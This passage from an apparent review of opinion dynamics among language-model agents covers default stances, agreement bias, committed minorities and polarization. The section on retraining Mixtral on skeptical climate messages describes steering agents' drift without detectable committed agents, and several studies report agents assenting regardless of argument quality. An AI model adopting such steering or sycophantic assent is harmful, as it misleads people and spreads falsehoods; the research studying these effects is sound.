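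Convergence between the two agents is equally ambiguous, because they can come closer together without either persuading the other. If the agent at +1 revises at the same time, its partner pulls it down by 0.4 and the default pulls it up by 0.2, so it ends at +0.8 and the gap between the two shrinks from 2 points to 0.4. Without influencing each other, they would have ended at 0 and +1.2, and the gap would still have shrunk to 1.2.

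### Which pull is strongest

To estimate the strengths, Brockers and colleagues had pairs of agents discuss one of twelve topics for five rounds in three-sentence messages. The topics included climate change, the shape of the Earth, abortion, free will, and whether pizza is better than sushi. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model. Each began with one of five stances, instilled by a short monologue in its prompt that another copy of the model had written from that position. The researchers ran 25 dialogues for every topic and every pair of starting stances.

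This design helps distinguish the influences on an agent's opinion. The researchers pair every starting stance with every other, so they can compare how an agent at −1 moves when its partner is at −2, 0 or +2. Movement that stays the same regardless of the partner's position must have a cause other than that position. Asking about both a statement and its negation separates the default stance from the agreement bias.

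In most dialogues, the two agents moved towards the same point, which depended on the topic, and most of the movement came in the first round. That point was close to the scientific consensus on questions that had one, and closer to neutral on matters of taste. This fits the earlier finding in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) that networks of agents tended to converge on the scientifically accurate view.

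The relative strength of the pulls depended on the model. The table leaves out the attachment to the first speaker, which predicted very little. It was negative in five of the six models, meaning that second speakers tended to move away from the opening stance.

| Model | Default stance or other agent | Agreement bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Default stance somewhat stronger | About as strong as the other two pulls |
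| Qwen 2.5 7B | Default stance stronger | Negative |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Default stance stronger | Moderate |
| DolphinMixtral | Default stance stronger | Moderate |
| GPT-4o mini | Other agent tends to be stronger | Close to zero |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Other agent tends to be stronger | Close to zero |

(DolphinMixtral is a version of Mixtral that its developers retrained to remove the usual safety training.)

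The last two rows are weak evidence that more capable models respond more to arguments. GPT-4o mini and Grok moved least of all the models. The other agent accounts for a larger share of their movement mainly because the competing pulls are weak, and two Grok agents ended about as far apart as they began. Even for these two models, an equation with only the default-stance term predicted the shifts better than one with any other single term. As Brockers and colleagues acknowledge, the two models also differ from the others in their training and hosting, so capability is only one possible explanation. Neither is a reasoning model, and both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

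A model's stated opinion does not always match the default stance its agents drift towards in a discussion. The two were close on climate change. When asked without an assigned stance, Llama rated the statement that climate change is an important issue at +2.00, and its agents drifted towards +1.84. But it rated the statement that social media has a positive impact on society at +0.78, while the fitted default stance in discussions was −1.93, so predicting drift from the rating would have given the wrong direction. The two measures correlate across topics, but running the discussion without a biased source is a safer way to find out which stance agents will drift towards.

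Some of the drift may come from agents dropping an assigned role. In one case, the researchers told Llama to write as someone who strongly disagrees that vaccines are necessary. It instead wrote a disclaimer about being a conversational AI and defended vaccination, and the resulting agent's opinion measured +1.99 before the discussion started. In another attempt with the same instruction, the agent's opinion measured −1.98, as intended. If an agent began in its assigned role and dropped it partway through the discussion, its partner would appear to have persuaded it.

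### Training a different default stance

If the default stance comes from training, further training should move it. Brockers and colleagues tested this with Mixtral and about 30,000 Telegram messages about climate change, some of them far from the scientific consensus. GPT-4o mini rated each message on the five-point scale. The researchers then trained five versions of Mixtral, each on the 725 messages closest to one point on the scale, from strong denial to strong concern. They gave each agent a starting stance that matched its training and fitted a separate default stance for each version.

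The less skeptical the messages a model was trained on, the higher its default stance. The version trained on the most skeptical messages had a negative default stance, so its agents drifted towards denying that climate change is important. Agents using the other models didn't do this, even when their prompts assigned strong disagreement. The original Mixtral showed a weaker version of the same pattern, which means prompting alone had some effect on it.

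The other agent also tended to have more influence in the retrained version. The researchers suggest that this is because each agent's default stance now lies near its starting stance. Two agents with opposite views then no longer both slide towards one point, and more of the remaining movement depends on what the other agent writes.

The test covers one model and one topic, but it implies that someone who can retrain an open model can change which opinion its agents drift toward without placing any committed agents in the network. Anyone looking only for agents that keep pushing one side would miss this.

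### Updates that averaging cannot produce

Brockers and colleagues assume that the pulls add up and grow in proportion to distance. Dhayalkar measures how a model responds to each combination of two positions, without making either assumption. The tests cover eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and 45 claims, of which fifteen are true, fifteen are popular myths and fifteen have no settled answer.

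In each exchange, the prompt contains a conversation in which the agent appears to have already given its confidence in a claim, such as 35%. The agent then sees another participant's estimate, such as 80%, and gives an updated number. The agent's first estimate and the other participant's each take seven values from 5% to 95%. Dhayalkar tests all 49 combinations in four wordings: neutral, confident, unsure, and neutral but long-winded. In a control condition, the agent sees no estimate from another participant, only a request to reconsider. There are 73,080 exchanges in total.

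If agents averaged, the new number would always lie between the two old ones. Often it did not. An agent at 35% that reads 50% and answers 60% has left the range of the two opinions, and 22% to 68% of updates did so, depending on the model. Dhayalkar also computes a realized weight, the share of the distance to the other participant that the agent covers:

$$w=\frac{x_i'-x_i}{x_j-x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the agent's old and new positions, and $x_j$ is the other participant's position. Averaging requires $w$ to be between 0 and 1. However, $w$ was negative in 5% to 24% of exchanges between participants at least 30 percentage points apart, so in those exchanges the agent moved away from the other participant's position.

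| Model | Outside the range | Outside, beyond the model's own drift | Away from the other participant | Drift on true claims | Drift on myths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
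| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

Dhayalkar concludes that agents actively repel one another, but much of the pattern may simply be drift that also occurs in the control condition. The third column counts only the updates outside the range that this drift cannot explain, which leaves 4% to 13% for seven of the eight models. The two estimates were also equal in one seventh of the combinations, so the range was a single point and almost any movement counted as leaving it.

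A negative weight can also occur without repulsion. In the earlier example, the agent at −1 moved up by 0.8 when its partner was at −2, so the formula gives a weight of 0.8/(−1) = −0.8. The partner did attract the agent, but the pull toward the default stance was stronger. Similarly, the agent whose partner was at +1 would get a weight of 0.7, although the true interaction strength was 0.2. The realized weight is calculated from all of the agent's movement, whatever its cause, so it can't show how much was a reaction to the message.

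The last two columns show how much the average of two agents' estimates changes after each reads the other's. If both agents gave equal weight to their own estimate and the other's, the average would stay the same. The two smallest models moved up by about the same amount on true claims and on myths, so their drift can't reflect knowledge of the facts. Llama did better, moving up on true claims and down on myths, but the messages contained no arguments or evidence, so the knowledge must have come from its training.

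### From one exchange to 10,000 agents

A small drift can add up over many rounds. If each round raises a population's mean confidence by 0.02, thirty rounds raise it from 0.3 to 0.9. Dhayalkar proves that a constant upward drift eventually takes a population to full confidence from any starting point. In practice, the drift is unlikely to stay constant. In the equation of Brockers and colleagues, for example, the pull of the default stance weakens as agents approach it and disappears when they reach it.

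To see what happens with measured drifts, Dhayalkar fitted a rule to each model's responses. The rule gives the new position for any pair of positions by interpolating between the measured combinations. Populations of 10,000 simulated agents then followed this rule for thirty rounds, with each agent reading one randomly chosen neighbor per round. Running the real models at that scale would have taken about 500 million updates per model.

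Populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims. The two smallest Qwen models did so reliably, Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 83% of runs, and Gemma 3 4B did so in 88%. Size alone does not explain this, since populations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen rejected the same claims. Dhayalkar also ran 640 populations of twelve live agents for eight rounds, and the results agree with those of the larger simulations. On false claims, live Qwen 7B agents finished with a mean confidence of 0.73 and Gemma 3 agents with 0.79, compared with 0.14 for Llama.

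These population runs tested only two false claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains. Across all fifteen myths, Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 drifted slightly downwards on average, as the table shows, so their populations might have rejected a different pair. The result shows that discussion can entrench a falsehood, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

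Wording also had large effects. With the same network, starting positions and sequence of encounters, Qwen 7B populations finished at a mean of 0.76 when messages were neutral, 0.73 when they were neutral but long-winded, 0.48 when the other participant sounded certain, and 0.49 when the other participant sounded unsure. Length evidently made little difference, while expressing either confidence or doubt made a large one. A rule that simply gave confident speakers more weight would not predict that certainty and doubt have nearly the same effect.

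In the large runs, neither the number of neighbors nor algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected a network is, explained any of the variation in the final mean, consistent with the claim in the paper's title that network topology does not matter. This result challenges the classical models less than it seems to, because when agents average with symmetric weights, the group ends at its starting mean in any connected network, and connectivity affects only how fast it gets there. The networks also came from three standard random families, none of which groups like-minded agents together. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) grouped such agents in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* and found that structure could change the outcome.

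Changing the starting mean is a better test of whether agents average their opinions. Under symmetric averaging, raising the starting mean by 0.1 raises the final mean by 0.1. The same increase had almost no effect on the final mean for the two smallest Qwen models, and raised it by only 0.02 to 0.05 for Qwen 7B, Mistral and the two Gemma models. In most populations, the final mean therefore depended much less on the starting mean than it would if agents only averaged.

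Dhayalkar also added committed agents, fixed at 95% confidence that the claim was true. Even when they made up 10% of the population, they changed the final mean by at most 0.15. The additive equation offers a reason. Suppose that 10% of agents stay at +2, the default stance is −1, the strengths are 0.2 and 0.4 as before, and the pulls don't fade. A neutral agent meets a committed one in only a tenth of its encounters, but the default stance pulls on it every time. The neutral agents settle where the two pulls cancel:

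$$0.1\times0.2\,(2-x)+0.4\,(-1-x)=0,\qquad x\approx-0.86$$

Under the DeGroot model, the same committed agents would eventually bring everyone to +2, but here they move the others by 0.14. The default stance acts like retention in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that it draws all agents to one point instead of each back to its own starting opinion.

According to Dhayalkar, committed agents split a population rather than winning it over. With 10% committed agents, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen 3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama. But a run counted as consensus only if the standard deviation of final positions was below 0.12. If the standard deviation includes the committed agents, they can push it above that threshold even when all the other agents agree. For example, if 90% of agents are at exactly 0.3 and 10% stay at 0.95, the standard deviation is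 0.195. At least some of the measured fragmentation could therefore be the distance between the committed agents and a fairly united majority.

The live populations had only twelve agents and used only the neutral wording, so they do not test the fitted rule for the other wordings or for committed agents. Dhayalkar also notes that the models are far smaller than the leading ones and that a single number captures little of a belief. The agents had to answer with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning before they revised.

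### Reasons or assent

An agent responds to reasons if the content of an argument affects how much it revises its opinion. A sound argument should move it further than a flawed one for the same conclusion, and further than the conclusion alone. If it moves equally far in all three cases, it is agreeing regardless of the reasons given.

The agents in Dhayalkar's experiment saw only an estimate and a tone of voice, with no supporting reasons. Moving towards a bare estimate can still be sensible. If a well-informed colleague thinks a claim is 80% likely, for example, that colleague may have seen other evidence. Two copies of one language model have the same training, so the second copy's estimate gives the first much less information unless the second copy's prompt contains something new.

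Experiments with full arguments have had mixed results. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (published in 2025 as *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*), Cau, Pansanella and colleagues had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has gradually replaced every part. They chose it because science offers no answer for the agents to converge on. The agents ran on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and their opinions were scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each encounter, one agent argued for its view, and the other replied that it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument.

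Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from agents who agreed with the statement more than the Mistral agents did, but as few as 20% from agents who agreed with it less. Llama agents showed the same asymmetry, but more weakly. Cau and colleagues call this selective agreement and distinguish it from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with one's conversation partner whatever that partner's position.

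The selection does not seem to depend on the quality of the arguments, though. Most Mistral agents came to agree with the statement that the ship is still the same, but in another debate most also came to agree that it is completely different. Agents following the better argument should have favored the same answer in both debates. This looks like what Brockers and colleagues call an agreement bias. Llama agents were more consistent. They ended up agreeing that the ship is the same and mildly disagreeing that it is completely different.

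The scoring rule also affects how much the agents appear to resist one another. As Cau and colleagues explain in the 2026 follow-up, accepting an argument moves an agent one point towards the speaker, and rejecting it moves the agent one point away. A person who finds an argument unconvincing usually keeps the same opinion. Under this rule, an agent that writes "reject" is scored as more extreme even if its text doesn't express a more extreme view, so some of the apparent backfire comes from the rule itself.

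Cau, Pansanella and colleagues also looked for fallacies, such as irrelevant premises and empty appeals to authority. A classifier flagged 16% to 27% of the arguments, and after reading a flagged one, agents changed their stance in 54% to 79% of cases, depending on the setting. The published abstract says that fallacies play a measurable role in opinion change, but the main text doesn't report how often agents changed their stance after an argument without a fallacy, which is needed to support that claim. If that rate were the same, the fallacies would have added nothing. The figures also count any change of one point, which can include moves away from the speaker's position. They do show that agents often change their stance even when the argument they read is flawed.

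The follow-up contains more direct evidence of assent. Gemma 3 agents, half starting at each end of the scale, argued about the ship for 100 rounds and hardly changed their opinions. The researchers then repeated the experiment, changing only the prompt, which now included the distribution of opinions among the agent's neighbors. This time many agents changed their opinions if they had enough contact with the other side. An agent on the disagreeing side that heard from one on the agreeing side almost always moved towards the speaker's view when most of its neighbors were closer to that view.

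Some evidence suggests that reasons also matter. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde had agents decide how much funding to give a project and found that their tendency to seek consensus depended partly on whether compelling reasons to change seemed absent.

A fuller test would compare matched groups of agents. Three growould read messages with the same conclusion, length and tone. One message would pad the conclusion with neutral text, one would give a flawed argument for it, and one would give a sound argument. A control group would reconsider its opinion without reading a message. Suppose the control group moved by 0.5 points, the group that read the padded conclusion by 0.7, and both groups that read arguments by 0.9. Drift would then account for 0.5 points of the movement, the bare conclusion for 0.2, and the presence of an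 argument for another 0.2, with no additional effect from the argument's soundness.

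## Where a population drifts when nobody tries to influence it

When no outside source pushes one side, any change in a population's mean stance must come from the agents themselves. Chuang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this change can be large. They simulated ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each with a persona and a starting opinion. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported its reaction, which a separate model scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

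All fifteen topics had known answers, from whether global warming is a conspiracy to whether the sky is blue on a sunny day. The researchers tested each topic with a true claim and a false one, in separate runs. Two agents started at each of the five points on the scale, so the initial mean was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.49. The table gives the averages at the end of the runs. In some runs, the prompt also told agents to favor information that supported their beliefs (weak confirmation bias) or to believe only such information (strong confirmation bias).

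| Prompt | False claims: mean (standard deviation) | True claims: mean (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added bias | −1.33 (0.60) | +0.52 (0.66) |
| Weak confirmation bias | −0.96 (0.87) | +0.56 (0.95) |
| Strong confirmation bias | −0.90 (1.24) | −0.10 (1.52) |

Without the added bias, the agents moved towards the accurate view, and the spread of their opinions shrank by more than half. They rejected false claims more firmly than they accepted true ones. The correction from the section on measurement splits this result into a stance of about 0.93 towards the truth and a tendency to disagree of about 0.41. The split is approximate because the false claims were not exact negations of the true ones.

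The starting opinions mattered less than one might expect. When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, they ended at −1.3. The effect was less clear when all ten began by strongly denying that warming is real, as they moved only from −2 to −1.2.

Much of this drift happens even without conversation. In a control condition, agents with the same personas reported their opinion ten times without reading anyone else's tweets, and their answers also tended to move towards the truth. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction can still magnify a single agent's bias, overturn it or create a new one, depending on how many agents take part.

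Opinions stayed about as spread out as they were at the start only under strong confirmation bias, where agents were instructed to dismiss all contrary information. This is weak evidence that such populations divide on their own, since an agent that follows that instruction will obviously keep its opinion.

### Destinations other than the truth

Later experiments confirmed that starting opinions have little influence, but did not confirm that agents always end up at the truth. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* used topics that have no correct answer, including Bitcoin, veganism, euthanasia and remote work. Twenty agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash exchanged messages for 80 rounds. They usually reached near-consensus on a position that depended on the topic. Populations that began mostly in favor of Bitcoin could end up against it, whereas those that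 began against it tended to stay there. On veganism, populations drifted toward support.

When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the DeGroot model's weighted average of the starting opinions gave the right category 32% of the time, no better than guessing. But the model did predict how fast the agents would converge. In theory, disagreement halves every

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

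rounds, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, by absolute value, of the matrix of weights that agents give one another. It is usually smaller in better-connected networks. A value of 0.9 gives a halving time of 6.6 rounds, and 0.8 gives 3.1. The measured times were close to the formula. However, the prompts told each agent how much weight to put on its own opinion and on its neighbors', so the agents were partly following the DeGroot model on instruction.

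Some of Dhayalkar's populations adopted false beliefs, which challenges the idea of a drift towards truth more directly. In the live populations, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Nasim and Fay also found drift and a loss of stance diversity in their runs without campaigns.

### An equation for the drift

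Probine and colleagues tested which parts of the classical models describe this drift. Thirty agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents ran on Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3, in versions with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the nine combinations of language model and topic, the researchers fitted eight equations to 24 runs and tested the predictions on eight new runs.

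Four of the equations used different combinations of averaging, retention and a preference for similar opinions. The preference works like a softer version of bounded confidence, in which a neighbor's weight falls gradually as the difference in opinion grows. The other four included a pull towards the same position for all agents, which represents the default stance.

Adding the shared pull improved the predictions by far the most. It reduced the cumulative error in the predicted mean by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. The reductions for Gemma were in between, except on climate change, where the error rose slightly because the simpler equations already fitted well. Retention hardly improved the predictions, and the preference for similar opinions changed the error by a few percent at most. For several combinations, an equation with no influence from neighbors gave the best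 predictions of the mean or of the whole distribution.

In the full equation, an agent's next stance is

$$x_i(t+1)=s\,x_i(t)+q\,N_i(t)+r\,x_i(0)+p\,d$$

Here $N_i(t)$ is the average stance of the agents that agent $i$ reads, $r$ is retention and $d$ is the shared position. The four weights add up to 1. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, the fitted values are:

- $s=0.653$ for the agent's own current stance
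- $q=0.018$ for its neighbors
- $r=0.020$ for its starting stance
- $p=0.309$ for the shared position, which is at $d=0.675$ on a scale from −1 to +1.

(The preference for similar opinions came out at zero for this combination, so it drops out of the equation.)

Agents post at random times and keep their previous score until they post again, so part of the 0.653 weight on the current stance comes from agents that haven't posted. The high weight is therefore weak evidence of stubbornness. It affects how quickly the population moves more than where it goes. The shared position accounts for 89% of the remaining weight.

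To find where the population ends up, average both sides of the equation over all agents. If every agent has about the same number of readers, the average of $N_i(t)$ is just the population mean $\bar{x}(t)$, which gives

$$\bar{x}(t+1)=(s+q)\,\bar{x}(t)+r\,\bar{x}(0)+p\,d$$

In the long run the mean stops changing, so both $\bar{x}(t+1)$ and $\bar{x}(t)$ equal some final value $\bar{x}^*$. Moving the terms with $\bar{x}^*$ to one side, and using the fact that $1-s-q=r+p$, gives

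$$\bar{x}^*=\frac{r\,\bar{x}(0)+p\,d}{r+p}=\frac{0.0203\,\bar{x}(0)+0.3086\times0.6751}{0.0203+0.3086}\approx0.63+0.06\,\bar{x}(0)$$

A population that starts at a mean of −0.5 ends near 0.60, and one that starts at +0.5 ends near 0.66, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.06. Each step closes 33% of the remaining distance to the final mean. The population that starts at −0.5 is at −0.14 after one step, at +0.11 after two, and within about 0.02 of its final value after ten. Some agents may have more readers than others, but this hardly affects the result because the neighbor weight is only 0.018.

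The starting mean matters so little because its share in the final mean is $r/(r+p)$, and here the shared pull $p$ is fifteen times stronger than retention $r$. If $p were zero, the same tiny retention would return the population to its starting mean. For the other eight combinations, the same calculation gives the starting mean a share of roughly 0.12 at most.

The equation also predicts that differences between agents will shrink. If two agents read the same neighbors, subtracting one agent's equation from the other's cancels both the neighbors and the shared position. Only the starting stances are left to keep them apart:

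$$x_i^*-x_j^*=\frac{r}{1-s}\,[x_i(0)-x_j(0)]\approx0.06\,[x_i(0)-x_j(0)]$$

So two agents that start at −1 and +1 finish about 0.12 apart, even though they have barely influenced each other. The real spread is probably wider, because the equation leaves out the randomness in how language models choose words. Adding the shared pull did little to improve predictions of the variance.

The shared position may reflect an opinion built into the model, but Probine and colleagues note that it may also reflect the prompts, the way models tend to write about a topic, and the scoring method. For example, if the method scored everything a model wrote 0.1 too high, the fitted position would also be about 0.1 too high. Brockers and colleagues measured stances differently in their two-agent experiments and also found a pull towards a default stance, so the scoring method is unlikely to explain all of this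 pull.

### Why other studies favor the Friedkin-Johnsen model

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that dialogues between language models are largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which has no shared position. Five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. The researchers chose a fictional person so that the language models would have little prior knowledge. They ran separate groups on GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, scored how positive each message was, and fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen weights. The Friedkin-Johnsen model described the opinions well for every group except Mistral Large.

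The choice of topic probably explains some of the disagreement with Probine and colleagues. Models have been trained extensively on climate change and not at all on this Noah, so their default stance on Noah should be weaker, although they may still tend to speak well of people.

The fitting method also makes a default stance hard to detect. Each discussion began with one agent at each of five positions, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the researchers could give any agent any weight. Suppose the scale runs from −1 to +1 and all five agents move to +0.6. The language model's default stance could be +0.6, but an averaging model can produce the same result by giving most of the weight to the two positive agents. Starting all the agents below zero could distinguish these explanations, because an averaging model would keep them below zero, while a default stance would still move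 them towards +0.6. Probine and colleagues varied the starting distribution, so their fits are more informative on this point.

The prompts may account for another part of the difference. He and colleagues used two versions of the prompt. In the one meant to match the DeGroot model, agents saw their own previous message and the others' current ones. In the Friedkin-Johnsen version, each agent also saw its own first message, which encourages the retention that the researchers then estimated. They estimated retention only for this version, so their results don't show how much the first message added.

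A reminder evidently isn't enough for strong retention, though. Probine and colleagues also restate the starting opinion in their prompt and call it the agent's "stable perspective", yet retention never exceeded 0.04. With He and colleagues' reminder, average retention was only 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the model.

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) compared the two kinds of model directly. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Over five rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbor, and revised the probabilities it gave to its top five diagnoses. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the DeGroot model, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and a model in which each agent moves towards a hidden "anchor" that can lie anywhere. The Friedkin-Johnsen model is the special case where the anchor is the agent's starting opinion.

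They ran ten cases three times with each language model. For each case, they fitted the equations to two runs and used the fitted equations to predict every change of opinion in the third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average change.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases where the hidden anchor did best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
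| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The hidden anchor was clearly needed to explain only Llama's runs. In 77% of them, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value, compared with about a quarter of runs with the other two language models. Neither classical model allows such a rise. In one Llama run, agents that started at about 0.60 for COVID climbed to 0.93. The estimated strength of the pull toward the anchor was similar for all three language models, but Llama's anchors were much further from the starting opinions.

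These scores give little support to the Friedkin-Johnsen model either. Even for gpt-oss, it predicted the changes only slightly better than guessing the average change would have. The task also makes it hard to separate retention from a default stance, because the agents weren't assigned opinions. Each began with the model's own answer, which may already be close to the position it would drift towards. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model and one task. The groups didn't reliably drift towards the truth. Llama's groups moved the most but settled on the correct disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

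### Compromise

Some populations converge because agents compromise, which is a separate process from drifting towards a default stance. Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, had 18 agents without personas discuss whether an item should receive full, partial or no funding. Pairs of agents met at random 90 times. In one version, agents chose one of the three options after each meeting, and in the other they wrote a free response.

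With the multiple-choice format, nearly all populations that began with a disagreement ended up agreeing on partial funding. All 20 runs ended this way in 83% of the setups with Llama 3 and 97% of those with Mistral. Populations that began in full agreement on another option almost always kept it. If partial funding were simply the models' default stance, those populations would have moved towards it too, so the agents were apparently responding to the disagreement itself.

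Free responses gave more varied results. When the item was a neutral "Thing A" and the three positions started with equal support, 97% of Llama agents ended up favoring partial funding, while 91% of Mistral agents ended up in the "no funding" category. Cisneros-Velarde counted agents that declined to name an amount as "no funding", and most of these Mistral agents had declined to name one rather than rejected the item.

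The answer format also affected whether the models' safety training influenced the outcome. When every agent began in favor of fully funding "destructive bombs", only 6% of Llama agents still did after writing free responses, many of which raised ethical concerns, compared with 77% of Mistral agents. With multiple choice, neither model's populations moved towards refusing to fund the bombs. A study that offers fixed options may therefore miss a default stance that agents would express in their own words.

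### What keeps a population divided

In the equation that Probine and colleagues fitted, anything that pulls all agents towards the same point reduces their differences, so a population stays divided only if something pulls different agents in different directions. Memory can do this because each agent has its own past. When Cisneros-Velarde gave agents their own two previous opinions, the share of multiple-choice setups that always ended in agreement on partial funding fell from 83% to 67% for Llama and from 97% to 73% for Mistral.

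Instructions about how to treat other agents also affect how close their opinions end up. In the Gemini experiment, the final standard deviation of opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.083 when the prompt stated how much weight agents should give their own opinions, and 0.165 when it only described them as self-confident or open-minded. The agents ended up fairly close together with both kinds of prompt.

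Agents that choose whom to talk to can also end up under different influences. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) found that agents can move to extreme positions in echo chambers, groups in which they mostly hear from those who agree with them. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the agents form such groups themselves. One thousand GPT-3.5 agents discussed gun control, an abortion ban or which US party to support, and reported their opinions on a five-point scale from left to right. In each round, an agent could keep its partner or ask for a random new one, and then wrote a message to persuade that partner.

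Neutral agents were the largest group at the start, with 40% of the population. Their share fell to 22.5% on party support, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, as the other agents split into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. Conversations within a camp became much more common and made up 49% to 88% of the total by the end.

The split depended on the agents' freedom to choose their partners. When Piao and colleagues replaced the self-organized network with a random or fixed one, a single camp came to dominate. This fits the other results in this section, which come from studies where agents had no such choice. It also limits what we can conclude from Probine and colleagues' finding about similar opinions, because they tested whether agents give more weight to like-minded neighbors but not what happens when agents can seek them out.

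The model's default stance still showed in the size of the camps, with the left-leaning camp larger on all three issues. To test the cause, the researchers paired agents that already agreed. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after one exchange, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. Some agents also wrote messages that contradicted their assigned opinions. For example, one supposedly neutral agent declared strong support for the Democrats.

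Piao and colleagues then told agents to check whether their messages and opinions matched their current position, and to rewrite them until they did. The camps became about equal in size, and the population remained polarized. The researchers conclude that interaction, not the model's bias, causes the polarization. The test supports this explanation of the split, although the check also makes it harder for agents to leave their camp. The model's default stance may remain, since the agents were repeatedly correcting its effects.

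Mixing the agents had much less effect once the camps had formed. The researchers intervened after 35 rounds, when the network had almost settled. Having agents hear only from moderates on the opposing side changed opinions by about 2%. Telling agents to be open-minded reduced polarization by 11.8%, the largest effect of the five interventions.

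## How far a fixed minority moves the other agents

In a plain averaging model, a single committed agent eventually brings everyone else to its position. But if a strong default stance also pulls on the agents, even a large committed minority may have little effect. Berjawi and colleagues measured the effect of a committed minority on language-model agents by varying the number of committed agents from 0 to 10 in a population of fifty. The committed agents stayed at +2, the top of the scale. Depending on the topic, this meant strong support for vaccine mandates, stricter AI regulation, stricter immigration policy or aggressive action on climate change.

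With ten committed agents, the mean stance of the neutral agents rose by 1.49 on AI regulation and by 1.89 to 1.92 on the other topics. Some of this would have happened anyway. With no committed agents, the mean rose by 0.02 on AI regulation and by 0.66 to 0.78 on the other three. Subtracting this baseline drift gives the net shifts:

| Committed agents | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration | Climate change |
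| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.18 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 1.44 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

A committed fifth of the population clearly had a large effect, but the evidence that very small minorities have one is weaker. Berjawi and colleagues conclude that two committed agents are enough to produce a measurable shift, but on climate change the neutral agents moved less with two committed agents than with none. Chance may explain this reversal, since the paper plots confidence intervals for the opinion trajectories but gives none for the total shifts. The immigration figures imply different starting averages in different settings, so they could also be off by a few tenths of a point.

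### Room on the scale

AI regulation has the largest net shift, probably because the agents had more room to move on that topic rather than because they were easier to persuade. On vaccine mandates, drift alone left the neutral agents 1.34 points from +2, so the committed agents could add at most 1.34, compared with 1.97 on AI regulation.

One way to allow for this is to compare how far from +2 the neutral agents ended with and without the minority. On AI regulation they ended 0.50 points away with ten committed agents and 1.97 points away with none, so the minority closed 75% of the distance. It closed 90% on immigration, 93% on vaccine mandates and 94% on climate change. By this measure, the agents resisted the minority most on AI regulation, which ranks last instead of first.

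A run with the minority at −2 would help with this problem and a more serious one. On three of the four topics, the committed agents argued for the side that the other agents drift towards on their own, so even after subtracting the drift, we can't tell whether the same minority could have moved them the other way. Llama 3.2 may write better arguments for vaccine mandates than against them, or may accept arguments for them more readily.

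Berjawi and colleagues name placing the minority at −2 as a natural next experiment. The neutral mean on vaccine mandates would then start 2.66 points from the minority instead of 1.34. If the minority again closed 93% of the distance, the neutral mean would end near −1.8. If the mean ended well above that, the default stance must have helped the minority at +2.

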